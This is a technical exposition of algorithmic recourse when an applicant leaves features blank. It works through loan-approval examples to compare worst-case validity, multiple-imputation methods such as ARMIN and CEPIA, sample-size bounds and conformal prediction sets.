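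Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately exclude this form of advice. In their model an action adds an amount to a feature, whereas earlier work on causal recourse set the feature to a fixed value. They point out that fixing the end value of every feature would "trivially shield" the counterfactual from uncertainty about the person. Excluding such advice makes sense for studying that uncertainty, but someone who has to advise on an incomplete form can still use the trivial solution, at least where the missing feature is one that people can change.

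A missing value is often not a case of robustness to input changes. Giving an applicant a target value instead of an amount to change helps only with the features that the target sets. If income is missing and only savings can change, "reach savings of 3" is no better than "raise savings by 2", and both fail for anyone who earns less than 4. Nobody can give an applicant a target for a missing age or birthplace.

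Even where a target is possible, the lender doesn't know its cost. An applicant with no savings needs $30,000 to reach savings of 3, while one who already has 3 or more needs to do nothing. The lender therefore can't tell whether the target is realistic, or whether closing a loan would be easier. Applicants know their own savings, so the lender could offer both options and let them choose.

The form of the advice also determines how to measure the applicant's effort. Leofante and colleagues' criterion C3, which came to 3 in the original example, overstates the effort if the applicant only has to save 1 more. But if the advice is a target, to earn 6 and have savings of 2, the effort is 3, and the advice succeeds if the applicant can reach the target.

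### Where the ideal comes from

Ahmad, Eckert and Teredesai (2019) cautioned in *The Challenge of Imputation in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Models* that acting on explanations from models with imputed values may lead to unsafe outcomes. Jiang and colleagues later remarked in passing that counterfactuals "should ideally capture validity for any missing feature values", but they didn't formalise this ideal or argue for it. Leofante, also an author of the survey, returned to the idea in 2026, writing with colleagues that recourse validity requires that incompleteness in some features not affect the classification. Their formal criterion C2 is weaker because it requires the action to work only for the true input.

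Jiang and colleagues cite Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2023) for the ideal, in *Counterfactual Explanation with Missing Values*, the first version of what became *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values*. But that version has a different goal, which is to give the applicant a small set of actions, each paired with a possible value of the missing feature, so that with high probability at least one is valid and takes little effort "whatever the values of missing features" are. In one example, the applicant earns $3,000 a month but hasn't disclosed it. The method returns three actions. One is to have one fewer late payment on record, and it is paired with an estimated income range of $553 to $5,831. The applicant can see that this action fits their income without disclosing it to the lender. It is also the best action for their complete record, while another of the three, closing four credit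 lines or loans, would fail.

Leaving probability aside, the difference is in the order of the quantifiers. A set of actions only has to include, for each possible income, some action that works. Under the ideal, one action has to work for every possible income, which is much harder to achieve. Kanamori and colleagues considered the single-action version. They note that an existing robust method can take a sample of possible imputations as its uncertainty set, and they use this as a baseline. They object that the resulting action often takes a lot of effort and that a single action can't show the applicant how the advice depends on the missing value.

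## What does validity under every imputation require, and when can it be met?

The strict requirement asks for one action that works for every complete record the incomplete form could stand for. Among such actions, the system looks for the cheapest:

minimise c(a) over all actions a in A, subject to h(x̂ + a) = +1 for every x̂ in I(x̃).

Kanamori and colleagues let a missing feature take any value in its domain, so the imputation space I(x̃) contains the applicant's true record x. An action that meets the constraint therefore also has recourse validity. This assumes that the domain includes the true value, that the classifier stays the same, and that the applicant follows the advice exactly.

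The set of available actions A can also depend on the missing values, since an applicant with one loan can't close two. If the number of loans is missing, A can include only actions the applicant could carry out whatever that number is. If it might be zero, the system can't advise closing any. A percentile-based cost causes a similar problem when the action changes the missing feature, because the cost then depends on the unknown value. The system then has to minimise something like the highest cost under any imputation.

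Béjar and colleagues call the specified features sufficient for a prediction if no choice of values for the unspecified features would change that prediction. An action that changes only observed features is therefore valid under every imputation exactly when the observed features, after the change, are sufficient for approval. In the loan example, where the lender approves if income + 2 × savings ≥ 10 and incomes range from 2 to 12, savings of 4 are sufficient, so the lender could approve the application without knowing the income.

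### The case for such a strict requirement

Imputation depends on an assumption about which values are likely, and the lender can't check that assumption if people's income affects whether they report it. The worst-case constraint uses no probabilities, so it doesn't matter why the value is missing. The applicant also doesn't have to disclose anything.

Requiring validity under every imputation also protects the individual. Advice that works for 90% of possible incomes may suit a lender with thousands of applicants, but each applicant may follow it only once. In the loan example, the advice fails only for the people with the lowest incomes.

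Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that recourse is a kind of contract. In their example of the applicant whose working hours fall, the bank must either grant the loan anyway, which may harm both sides, or break its promise and waste the applicant's effort. They conclude that the bank should make the advice robust before giving it. The argument seems even stronger for a blank income field, because the bank can see that the value is missing when it gives the advice, whereas nobody foresaw the cut in hours.

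The main objection is that the advice demands more effort. For a linear classifier, one can work out exactly how much more.

### Linear classifiers

The next two derivations are elementary and don't come from a particular paper. Let the score be f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D, with approval when f(x) ≥ b. Let M be the set of missing features, and suppose each missing feature j lies between l_j and u_j. Then

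f(x̂ + a) = f(a) + (sum of w_i x_i over observed features) + (sum of w_j x̂_j over M).

Only the last sum depends on the imputation, and each of its terms can take its lowest value independently of the others. That value occurs at l_j if the weight is positive, as for income, and at u_j if it is negative, as for debt. Write x⁻ for the record with every gap filled in this least favourable way. An action works for every imputation if and only if

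f(x⁻ + a) ≥ b.

This is the ordinary recourse problem for a single complete record, so any existing method can solve it. In the loan example, the missing income becomes 2, so the condition is 2 + 2 × (1 + a) ≥ 10. The applicant has to raise savings by 3, or $30,000, compared with $20,000 if the lender knew the income. In effect, this is still single imputation, but the lender picks the value for its effect on the score rather than as an estimate of the income.

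The table compares the advice for applicants who all have savings of 1 and leave their income blank.

| True income | Rise in savings needed | Advised after mean imputation | Advised under every imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 (fails) | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 (fails) | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The strict advice always works, but only the applicant who earns 2 needs to save the full $30,000. The applicant who earns 9 already qualifies and doesn't need to save any of it.

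For someone whom the classifier would reject on complete data, the number of extra points the strict requirement demands is

P = sum over M of |w_j| × |x_j − x_j⁻|,

that is, the weight of each missing feature times the distance from its true value to its least favourable one. If the person makes up the points by changing feature k, the extra change is P/|w_k|. For the loan applicant this is 1 × (4 − 2)/2 = 1, or $10,000. The lender doesn't know x_j, but it does know that P can't exceed the sum of |w_j|(u_j − l_j), the weight of each missing feature times the width of its range.

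The premium therefore grows with the weight of the missing feature. Suppose the rule were 3 × income + 2 × savings ≥ 18. If the lender knew the income, the applicant would still be 4 points short and would still need to raise savings by 2. With the income blank, the worst record scores 8, so savings must rise by 5. The premium is the difference of 3, up from 1 when income had a weight of 1.

The premiums for several missing features add up, because the worst record combines the lowest income with the highest debt even if hardly anyone has both. Whether such a combination should count as possible is discussed later. Under a percentile cost, effort can also grow faster than the size of the change. If savings of 1, 3 and 4 put someone at the 50th, 80th and 90th percentiles, the cost is 0.92 for moving from 1 to 3 and 1.61 for moving from 1 to 4, so a 50% larger increase in savings raises the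 cost by about 76%.

### Monotone classifiers

The same shortcut works for many nonlinear classifiers. A classifier is monotone in a feature if moving that feature in the favourable direction never turns an approval into a rejection. For example, a lender's model is monotone in income if a higher income never causes it to reject an applicant it would otherwise approve.

Suppose the classifier is monotone in every missing feature, and let x⁻ again have the least favourable value for each one. Any other imputation x̂ differs from x⁻ only in the missing features, and always in the favourable direction. Adding the same action a to both records doesn't change this, so if h(x⁻ + a) = +1 then h(x̂ + a) = +1 as well. With k missing features, the imputation space is a box with 2^k corners, but checking the action at one corner, x⁻, is enough. The classifier doesn't have to be monotone in the observed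 features.

Without monotonicity, the least favourable value may lie in the middle of the range. For example, a lender might approve people with incomes below 3 under a subsidised scheme and those with incomes above 8 under its normal rules, but reject everyone in between unless they have large savings. Checking only incomes of 2 and 12 would find no problem, and an applicant who earns 5 would get bad advice.

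### When no action works

For a linear classifier, an action exists if and only if the applicant can gain at least b − f(x⁻) points, the shortfall of the worst record. If a missing feature has no limit in the unfavourable direction, this shortfall is infinite. For example, if debt is missing and the lender assumes no maximum, no amount of saving is enough for every possible debt. The lack of an upper limit on income doesn't matter, because a high income only helps.

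Limits on what the applicant can do are probably a more common obstacle. Suppose the loan applicant can save at most $20,000 more before they need the money. That would add 4 points, which is exactly enough at their true income of 4, but the worst record needs 6. So no action they can take meets the strict requirement, even though saving the $20,000 would work for this applicant.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that with a linear classifier, robust recourse exists if the score depends on at least one feature that people can change without limit. Their result concerns small perturbations, but the reasoning also covers missing values with bounded ranges, because a large enough change in that feature can make up any finite shortfall in the score. In practice, few people can increase a feature such as savings without limit.

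With nonlinear classifiers, recourse can exist for each possible value of a missing feature even when no single action works for all of them. Suppose a lender offers people under 50 only loans of at least 20 years, and everyone else only loans of at most 15 years. If an applicant's age is missing, every possible age has a suitable loan term, but no term suits them all. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which approval and rejection alternate in narrow stripes. Nobody in that example has robust recourse, even though everyone has ordinary recourse and can change every feature.

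They also prove that if people can change every feature, and there is at least one point whose whole neighbourhood is approved, then everyone has robust recourse because they can all move to that point. This assumes that any causal effects among the features are linear. For a missing feature that people can't change, the corresponding condition is that the applicant can reach observed values that are sufficient for approval whatever the missing value is. *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023) verifies whether recourse exists by using reachable sets, the points a person can get to with the actions open to them. For an incomplete form, the corresponding test is whether any reachable form is sufficient for approval.

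The lender can train the model in a way that makes robust recourse easier to find. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues added a training penalty that makes the classifier rely less on features people can't change and behave more linearly near the data. This generally increased the share of people for whom they found robust recourse. Accuracy fell by at most 3%, and it didn't fall on three of the five datasets. Based on the premium formula, a similar penalty on features that applicants often leave blank might also help, though it could make predictions worse for everyone who fills them in.

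### What to tell someone when there is no guaranteed action

If no action works for every possible income, the lender knows only that it can't guarantee any single piece of advice. It would be false to tell the applicant that nothing they do will lead to approval, since they may need only a small change, or none.

The lender can still make a true conditional statement. In the loan example, raising savings by a leads to approval for everyone whose income is at least 8 − 2a, so the lender can tell the applicant that another $20,000 in savings will be enough if they earn at least $40,000. The applicant can check this against their own income without disclosing it, and the statement doesn't require probabilities or limits on the range of possible incomes. Such a statement doesn't help someone who doesn't know the missing value either, such as a patient who hasn't had the test. If the classifier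 isn't monotone, the condition may also be harder to read, for example "below $30,000 or above $80,000".

### Adding the imputations one at a time

For a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, different actions may fail at different incomes, and there are infinitely many incomes to check. Robust optimisation deals with this by adding constraints only as it needs them. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, use the approach to protect people who don't carry out advice exactly. Their advice can name a range, such as a salary between $50,000 and $54,200, in which every value leads to approval. For missing values, the procedure would be:

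1. Pick one imputation and find the cheapest action that works for it.
2. Search the imputation space for the record x̂ on which this action leaves the lowest score.
3. If the action works even there, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the constraint h(x̂ + a) = +1, find the cheapest action that meets all the constraints so far, and return to step 2.

In the loan example, the lender might start from the mean income of 6, which gives a rise in savings of 1. The search finds that this action's lowest score is 2 + 2 × 2 = 6, at an income of 2. With a constraint added for that income, the smallest sufficient rise is 3. Its lowest score is exactly 10, so the procedure stops.

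The result is the lowest-cost valid action because each round minimizes cost under only some of the constraints. Leaving out constraints can't raise the minimum cost, so once a round's action meets the full requirement, no other valid action can cost less. The same method can prove that no valid action exists, because if no action meets the constraints collected so far, none can meet all of them. For the lender with the age rules, the constraints for a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old are enough to prove that no action is valid.

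Maragno and colleagues allow errors up to a fixed size in numerical features but none in categorical features. When a value is missing, step 2 would instead cover the whole range of that feature and keep the observed features fixed. If the missing feature is categorical, such as type of employment, the search can try each category.

The procedure doesn't always stop. Maragno and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees it will if the possible inputs are bounded and the score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it can't change faster than some fixed rate. Even then, the final action may miss the threshold by a small tolerance, which they set to one ten-millionth. Decision trees violate the continuity condition because their scores jump from one leaf (a final group of inputs) to the next. Every input in a rejecting leaf gets the same score, so step 2 may return one that is only just inside the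 leaf, and the next action then moves only slightly further. In one of their examples, the solutions need to get down to −1/2 but converge to −1/3, so the procedure never stops. To fix this, they replace the tree's score with a continuous one that falls as inputs move deeper into a rejecting leaf and gives the same classification except on the boundaries between leaves.

### Searching the whole space or checking a sample

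The guarantee depends on step 2. Maragno and colleagues write both the model and the search as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a tree, yes-or-no variables record which leaf an input falls into. For a neural network with ReLU units, which output either zero or a positive number, these variables record which units are active. A solver that finishes has covered the whole set, so if it finds no failure, none exists beyond the tolerance.

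The difficulty is running time. With features scaled from 0 to 1, Maragno and colleagues gave their method 1,000 seconds for each of 20 cases. For boosted ensembles of 100 trees on a diabetes dataset, it ran out of time in one case when each feature could be off by 0.01, and in all 20 when each could be off by 0.05. Single trees took a few seconds. Most of the time went into finding the next action, because every added constraint requires another copy of the model, while the search for a failure stayed fast. These times don't carry over directly to missing values, where usually only one or a few features are uncertain but each can vary over a much wider range.

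Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use the same alternating procedure for neural networks, but their gradient-based search can miss the worst case. Maragno and colleagues compared this method with the exact one on ten cases per network. With a required radius of 0.2, the gradient method's advice was robust in none of the cases on the banknote and diabetes datasets. The exact method's advice was robust in 100% of the banknote cases and 80% of the diabetes cases, and it ran out of time on the rest.

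Kanamori and colleagues adapted the algorithm to missing values as a baseline for their own method and called it RobustAR. It draws N possible imputations at random, adds the record produced by ordinary imputation, and requires the action to work for all of them. The procedure is the one above, except that step 2 only has to go through a finite list. It often stopped after about 10 rounds, even with 100 or more sampled records. The result is the cheapest action that works for the whole list, but RobustAR offers no guarantee for values that aren't on it. (How much its advice costs in experiments comes later, as does the version that requires an action to work only with a chosen probability.)

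In the loan example, the lowest of 100 incomes drawn evenly from the range 2 to 12 is about 2.1 on average. RobustAR would then recommend raising savings by 2.95, and someone who earns exactly 2 would score 9.9 and be rejected. The shortfall is small here, but it gets worse when more features are missing. If three features are missing and the draws are independent, only one record in 1,000 falls in the worst tenth of the range on all three. A sample of 100 includes such a record about 10% of the time.

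Kanamori and colleagues prove a related result about sample size. Suppose each missing feature has a range of width w and the draws are uniform. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, some sampled record lies within ε of the true one on every missing feature if

N ≥ ln(1/δ) × (w/2ε)^D*,

where D* is the number of missing features. For a 95% chance of coming within 5% of the range, this gives about 30 draws for one missing feature, 300 for two and 3,000 for three.

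These numbers are too low for people whose true values are the least favourable ones, and they matter most here. For a linear or monotone classifier, those values are at the ends of the ranges. The proof assumes that values within ε of the true one always cover a length of 2ε, but at the end of a range half of that length falls outside. For these people, w/2ε becomes w/ε, and the sample sizes rise to about 60, 1,200 and 24,000. Kanamori and colleagues used 100 draws in their experiments, from a distribution estimated with MICE, which will usually produce extreme values less often than uniform draws.

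For linear and monotone classifiers, adding the worst record x⁻ to the list guarantees validity over the whole imputation space and makes the other 100 records unnecessary. For other models, a system could use a sample to find most of the constraints with little computation, then run an exact search on the final action. If the exact search runs out of time, it is still unknown whether the advice works for every possible value, and the system shouldn't tell the applicant that it does.

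## How does recourse based on multiple imputation work?

An action that must work for every possible value of a missing feature often takes a lot of effort, and sometimes no such action exists. A few unlikely values may cause either problem. A lender can relax the requirement by letting the action fail for some values, as long as it works with a chosen probability. ARMIN (*algorithmic recourse with multiple imputation*) does this, and is the only dedicated method that Leofante and colleagues found. Kanamori and colleagues introduced it in a May 2024 revision of their 2023 paper.

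Two papers from later in 2026 address related problems. Galwaduge and Samarabandu acquire missing features instead of imputing them. Li, Sinnott and colleagues look for actions that work when it is unclear which features affect which (*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, 2026). Both papers include checks that would also be useful for ARMIN.

### Expected validity

Let D be a probability distribution over the imputation space, the set of complete records that agree with the form. The expected validity of an action a is the probability that it works for a record drawn from D:

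V(a) = P(h(x̂ + a) = +1), with x̂ drawn from D.

ARMIN's problem is then

minimise c(a) over all actions a in A, subject to V(a) ≥ ρ.

The confidence parameter ρ, between 0 and 1, is the lowest expected validity an action may have. Kanamori and colleagues set it to 0.75 in their main tests. Their method allows any distribution D, such as a uniform one, but they estimated D with MICE. If D matches the actual spread of the missing values among people who submit the same form, V(a) is the share of those people for whom the action works. If D doesn't match, V(a) may misstate that share.

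ARMIN builds on Donald Rubin's work on multiple imputation, where the analyst averages the results from several completed versions of the data. For each completed record, ARMIN checks whether an action leads to approval. The result is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the fraction of completed records for which the action works.

In optimisation, a chance constraint is a condition that must hold with at least a stated probability. Li and colleagues use one for a different kind of uncertainty, about which causal graph is correct. In their mortgage example, the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the easiest action that works under either assumption fails under the other. Their strict method requires an action to work under every causal graph that fits the data. Their relaxed method gives each graph a weight and requires the action to work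 under graphs that make up at least a set fraction of the total weight.

### An applicant with five possible incomes

The lender approves a loan if income + 2 × savings ≥ 10, and the applicant has savings of 1 and leaves the income blank. Suppose the income is equally likely to be 3, 4, 6, 8 or 9. Raising savings by a gets the loan approved if the income is at least 8 − 2a.

| Rise in savings | Incomes for which it works | Expected validity |
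|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 9 | 40% |
| 1 | 6, 8, 9 | 60% |
| 2 | 4, 6, 8, 9 | 80% |
| 2.5 | 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 | 100% |

With ρ = 0.75, the advice is to raise savings by 2, or $20,000, since any smaller rise fails at an income of 4 and works in at most 60% of cases. This happens to be exactly the rise needed by the applicant in the earlier sections, who earns 4. Requiring the advice to work for every income from 2 to 12 would increase the rise to $30,000. With the $20,000 rise, however, an applicant who earns 3 reaches a score of 9, which is still below the threshold.

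ARMIN averages the outcomes, not the incomes or the scores. The mean of the five incomes is 6, so mean imputation leads to a rise of 1. That rise brings the average score to exactly 10, so a rule based on average scores would accept it even though it fails for two of the five incomes. Li and colleagues avoid averaging the classifier's output because a large margin in one case could make up for failures in others.

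Expected validity makes the advice look somewhat better than it is for people who need it. An applicant who earns 8 or 9 already qualifies, but counts as a success for every rise in the table. Among the other three incomes, a rise of 2 works for two, which is 67% and not 80%. In general, if a share q of the possible records already qualifies and the action doesn't harm any of them, the success rate among the rest is

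(V(a) − q) / (1 − q).

A lender that knows the applicant would be rejected on complete data should therefore remove the incomes of 8 and 9 from D before applying ρ. With only 3, 4 and 6 left, ρ = 0.75 requires a rise of 2.5. Kanamori and colleagues test ARMIN only on people whom the classifier rejects on complete data, but they don't restrict D in this way.

### Turning the problem into an integer programme

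If the missing feature is a real number, the imputation space is infinite. ARMIN therefore draws N records x̂₁, …, x̂_N from D (N = 100 in the main tests) and replaces V(a) with V̂(a), the fraction of these records for which the action a works. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer linear programme, which a standard solver can handle.

For a linear classifier with score f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_D x_D and threshold b, the programme looks like this. Each feature d has a finite list of allowed changes a_{d,1}, a_{d,2} and so on, with costs c_d(a_{d,j}). The variable π_{d,j} is 1 if the action uses the j-th change for feature d, and 0 otherwise. The variable ν_n is 1 if the programme counts record n as a success. The solver has to

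minimise Σ_d Σ_j c_d(a_{d,j}) π_{d,j}

subject to

- Σ_j π_{d,j} = 1 for every feature d, so that each feature gets exactly one change (possibly zero);
- Σ_n ν_n ≥ ρN, so that there are enough successes;
- f(x̂_n) − b + Σ_d Σ_j w_d a_{d,j} π_{d,j} ≥ M(1 − ν_n) for every record n.

The left-hand side of the last condition is the record's score after the action, measured from the threshold. If ν_n = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so the classifier must approve the record. If ν_n = 0, the right-hand side is M, a negative number so low that every allowed action satisfies the condition, so that record does not restrict the choice of action.

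Suppose savings in the loan example can rise in steps of 0.5. Before any action, the five records are at −5, −4, −2, 0 and 1 relative to the threshold, so M can be −5. Since ρN = 3.75, at least four of the five ν's must be 1. A rise of 1.5 adds 3 points, and only three records are then at zero or above. A rise of 2 adds 4 points, moving the records to −1, 0, 2, 4 and 5, so four pass.

The ν's are not really necessary for a linear classifier, although ARMIN includes them. An action adds the same number of points to every record, so the records always reach the threshold in the same order, from the smallest shortfall to the largest. An action therefore covers ρN records if it covers the one at position ρN, rounded up, and any ordinary recourse method can find such an action. In the example, that record is the fourth, with an income of 4. With a linear classifier, then, ARMIN amounts to single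 imputation with a deliberately pessimistic value. If only the income is missing and ρ = 0.75, this value is roughly the 25th percentile of the possible incomes.

For other classifiers, the order in which records reach the threshold can depend on the action, and the programme gets much larger. It uses the same yes-or-no variables for network units and tree leaves as the exact search in the previous section, but each sampled record needs its own set. A record can be in a leaf only if all its features fall within that leaf's range after the chosen changes. The networks in the tests had 30 ReLU units, so 100 records require 3,000 of these variables. With 50 trees of 20 leaves each, 100 records would need 100,000.

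Kanamori and colleagues accept this size because integer programming has advantages over gradient-based search. It works for trees, which have no useful gradients, and it can handle percentile-based costs and categorical features. A solver that runs to completion also finds the lowest-cost action on the list. The fixed list of changes is limiting when features are continuous, so Leofante and colleagues adapted ARMIN to continuous data for their comparison and added a small margin past the threshold.

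### Ten small problems instead of one large one

With a large sample and a complex classifier, the solver often failed to find low-cost actions within the time limit. Kanamori and colleagues therefore split the problem up:

1. Pick 10 of the 100 sampled records at random.
2. Find the least-cost action that works for a share ρ of these 10, within 60 seconds.
3. Do this ten times, check every resulting action on all 100 records, and return the cheapest one that works for a share ρ of them.

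They report that this led to better actions than the full programme without taking longer overall. ARMIN is still slow for complex models. On the FICO credit dataset, it took about 0.1 seconds per person with logistic regression and nearly four minutes with a random forest.

The shortcut does not guarantee the action that takes the least effort, and it could return nothing if none of the ten actions passes the final check. With ρ = 0.75, an action must work for at least 8 of the 10 records. For a linear classifier, assuming changes of any size and no ties between records, such an action works for at least 75 of the full 100 about 51% of the time. The chance that all ten actions fall short is less than one in a thousand. For networks and forests, this chance depends on the model.

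### Choosing the confidence parameter

Kanamori and colleagues found that the best ρ differs from person to person, and they have no automatic way to choose it. However, their *path algorithm* computes how the cost changes as ρ increases. With N sampled records, V̂(a) can only be a multiple of 1/N, so solving the problem for each of these N values would be enough, but the algorithm skips most of them. It solves the problem for ρ = 1/N, finds the fraction of records that the resulting action covers, and sets the next ρ to that fraction plus 1/N.

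In the loan example, the algorithm starts at ρ = 0.2, where doing nothing is enough and covers 0.4 of the records. It then tries ρ = 0.6, which gives a rise of 1, and ρ = 0.8, which gives a rise of 2. The next value would be 1, but the algorithm as printed stops there without solving the problem for that value, so it never finds the rise of 2.5. One more round would fix this.

Setting ρ = 1 requires the action to work for every sampled record. This is robust recourse with the sample as its uncertainty set. RobustAR, the baseline from the previous section, is almost the same, but its uncertainty set also includes the record from ordinary imputation. This requirement is still weaker than validity under every imputation. In the example, ρ = 1 gives a rise of 2.5, which fails for someone who earns 2. A larger sample wouldn't help, because an income of 2 has zero probability under this D.

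Lowering ρ makes advice available to more people, but it can also replace advice that works with advice that doesn't. Li and colleagues measured both effects for uncertain causal graphs, in a simulation with 1,000 people where they knew the true graph. Their strict method found an action for 341 people, and it worked for 251. Their relaxed method found an action for 436, but it worked for only 184. So at least 67 people had working advice under the strict method and lost it under the relaxed one, presumably because the relaxed method found them an easier action. This suggests trying ρ = 1 first and lowering it only for people who would otherwise get no advice, or only advice too demanding to follow.

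In the first version of their paper, Kanamori and colleagues proposed CEPIA, a method that offers a set of actions and doesn't need a ρ. The set has up to four actions in the tests, and each is the best action for one of the sampled records. For every sampled record, CEPIA takes the lowest cost among the actions in the set that work, or a large penalty if none does. It looks for the set with the lowest average across the records.

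For the five incomes, the best set of two actions is to do nothing or to raise savings by 2.5. An applicant who knows their income picks the first if they earn 8 or 9 and the second otherwise, so the average rise is 3 × 2.5 / 5 = 1.5. With a single action that works for all five incomes, everyone has to raise savings by 2.5. Adding a rise of 1 to the set of two lowers the average to 1.2, and adding a rise of 2 as well lowers it to 1.1, which is the average rise applicants would need if the lender knew their incomes.

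Comparing all possible sets would take too long with 100 records, so CEPIA builds the set one action at a time. An extra action helps less when the set already contains more actions, a property called submodularity, so always adding the action that helps most achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction from the penalty. But the low averages depend on applicants choosing correctly, and those who don't know the missing value may be better off with ARMIN's single action.

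### How far to trust a sample of 100

Kanamori and colleagues prove two results about the sample. Proposition 2, covered in the previous section, concerns how many uniform draws it takes for one to land near the true record. With the 100 draws used in the tests, its formula gives a 95% chance that at least one draw lands within about 9% of the range from the true record when two features are missing, and within about 16% when three are missing.

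Having a record near the applicant's true values guarantees little for ARMIN, though, because at ρ = 0.75 the solver may ignore 25 of the 100 records, and that one may be among them. The result makes more sense for CEPIA, where it first appeared, because the best action for a record near the true one can become one of the options.

Proposition 3 addresses the more relevant question of how far V̂(a), the success rate on the sample, can exceed the expected validity V(a). With probability at least 1 − δ, every available action satisfies

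V̂(a) − V(a) ≤ √(2 ln Π(N) / N) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)).

The growth function Π(N) is the largest number of different patterns of success and failure that the available actions can produce on N records. The more patterns there are, the easier it is to find an action that does well on the sample by luck. For a linear classifier, records reach the threshold in a fixed order, so an action can only succeed on the first 0, 1, 2, … or N of them, and Π(N) is N + 1.

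For N = 100 and δ = 0.05, the two terms are 0.30 and 0.12, so the error can be as large as 0.43. If an action works for 75% of the sampled records, we can then say with 95% confidence only that it works for at least about 32% of D. Reducing the possible error to 0.05 would take around 12,400 records. The bound can be even weaker for other classifiers. The number of patterns can't exceed the number of actions, but ten allowed changes for each of five features give 100,000 actions. If they all produced different patterns, the error could be as large as 0.60.

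These figures are far too pessimistic for linear classifiers. The following argument, which is not from the paper, gives the exact average failure rate. Assume that changes can be of any size and that scores vary continuously, so no two records tie. Let r_n = b − f(x̂_n) be the shortfall of record n, and sort the shortfalls from smallest to largest. The least-cost action that covers k records raises the score by exactly the k-th shortfall.

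Now draw one more record from D. The action fails for it only if its shortfall is larger than the k-th. All N + 1 records come from the same distribution, so the new one is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined order. In N + 1 − k of these places its shortfall is too large. The probability of failure, averaged over samples, is therefore

(N + 1 − k) / (N + 1).

This failure rate is 26/101, or 25.7%, for an action that covers 75 of 100 records, barely above the 25% on the sample. It is 1/101, or about 1%, for an action that covers all 100. The rate can only be lower if the k-th record already qualifies, or if the allowed changes come in steps and the action overshoots. Results vary little between samples. The expected validity of an action that covers 75 of 100 records follows a beta distribution with parameters 75 and 26, and is at least 0.67 in 95% of samples, compared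 with the 0.32 from Proposition 3.

This also explains why a larger sample made little difference in the paper's tests. Kanamori and colleagues raised N from 100 to 500 and found that only the running time changed significantly. But they used logistic regression, a linear classifier. By the formula above, going from 100 records to 500 lowers the average failure rate only from 25.7% to 25.1%.

A random forest gives the solver more freedom, because actions that change different features can work for quite different records. The solver returns the lowest-cost action that passes on this particular sample. Suppose 20 low-cost actions each have an expected validity of only 0.70. Each has a 16% chance of working for at least 75 of the 100 records, so if their results were independent, at least one would pass 97% of the time. In practice the results aren't independent, because the solver tests every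 action on the same records, but it still tends to pick actions that passed by chance.

The remedy is to test the chosen action on new records, which is quick because it only requires running the classifier. Because the action is chosen before these records are drawn, the first term in Proposition 3 disappears, and with 1,000 new draws the measured success rate is at most 0.04 too high, at 95% confidence. Li and colleagues do this twice. They check every candidate on fresh samples and, of those that pass, keep the one requiring the least effort from the person. They then evaluate it on another sample, since choosing among the candidates that passed again favours those that did well by chance. ARMIN has no such step, because the 100 records in its final check include the ones the solver used to find the action.

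New draws still come from D, so they can't show whether D is right. Galwaduge and Samarabandu test their advice on real people instead. They take a group whose complete features are known, give advice based on some of the features, and count how often the advice fails once all of them are available. They use these results to set how confident the system must be before it gives advice early, so that, with 95% confidence, at most 20% or 30% of that advice fails. If the observed failure rate is 10% and the limit is 20%, their formula requires about 150 people.

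A lender could choose ρ in a similar way. It would take past applications with the income filled in, delete the income, run ARMIN with several values of ρ and keep the lowest value for which the advice fails rarely enough on the true incomes. The failure rate would be an average over applicants, so it would not be guaranteed for any individual applicant. It would also hold only if people who leave their income blank are similar to those who fill it in.

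## Which missing values should count as possible?

An action that works for every income the lender considers possible can still fail if the applicant's true income is outside that range. In the loan example, the lender approves if income + 2 × savings ≥ 10, and the applicant has savings of 1 and leaves the income blank. The applicant has to raise savings by 3 if the lowest possible income is 2, and by 4 if it is 0. The probabilistic requirement also depends on which incomes count as possible, since no value of ρ guarantees that the action works for someone whose income was given probability zero.

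Let S be the set of records that count as possible. For this lender, an action works for every record in S if it works for the lowest income in S, m, which requires a rise of (8 − m)/2. Ruling out low incomes makes the advice easier to follow, but the advice may then fail for anyone whose income the lender wrongly ruled out.

### The whole range, or only what fits the rest of the form

Even if a missing feature may take any value in its range, as in the imputation space of Kanamori and colleagues, the lender still has to decide what that range is. The lowest income in past applications is not a true limit, because the next applicant may earn less.

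The full range also includes odd combinations when several features are missing. Suppose the rule is income + 2 × savings − debt ≥ 10, and an applicant with savings of 1 leaves both income (2 to 12) and debt (0 to 6) blank. In the worst case, income is 2 and debt is 6, so savings must rise by 6. If lenders never let anyone borrow more than half a year's income, someone who earns 2 can owe at most 1, and the necessary rise falls to 3.5. Filling each gap with its least favourable value no longer finds the worst case, so the system has to search for the lowest score among the combinations that the borrowing limit allows.

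Excluding a combination of values is safe if a rule makes the combination impossible, but not if it is merely rare. A lender that excludes incomes of 2 for people with a master's degree because hardly any of them report one may be excluding some applicants' true income, and it should work out how often that will happen.

### A set that contains the true value 95% of the time

Conformal prediction is a way to build such a set without assuming a particular distribution. Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2024), in *Simultaneous Conformal Prediction of Missing Outcomes with Propensity Score ε-Discretization*, study sets for the missing values themselves, which is what recourse needs. A simple version for the loan form would work like this:

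1. Take past applicants who stated their income, and train a model on some of them to predict income from the rest of the form.
2. For n others, the calibration group, calculate the predicted income minus the stated income.
3. Sort these n overestimates from smallest to largest, and let q be the one at position 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new applicant, let S contain every income from the predicted one minus q upwards.

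With n = 99, q is the 95th smallest overestimate. If the model predicts an income of 6 and q is 2.6, S starts at 3.4 and savings must rise by 2.3.

The new applicant's overestimate is unknown, but if it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, it exceeds q at most 5% of the time. S therefore has 95% coverage. The model doesn't have to be accurate, although a poor one makes q larger and the advice more demanding.

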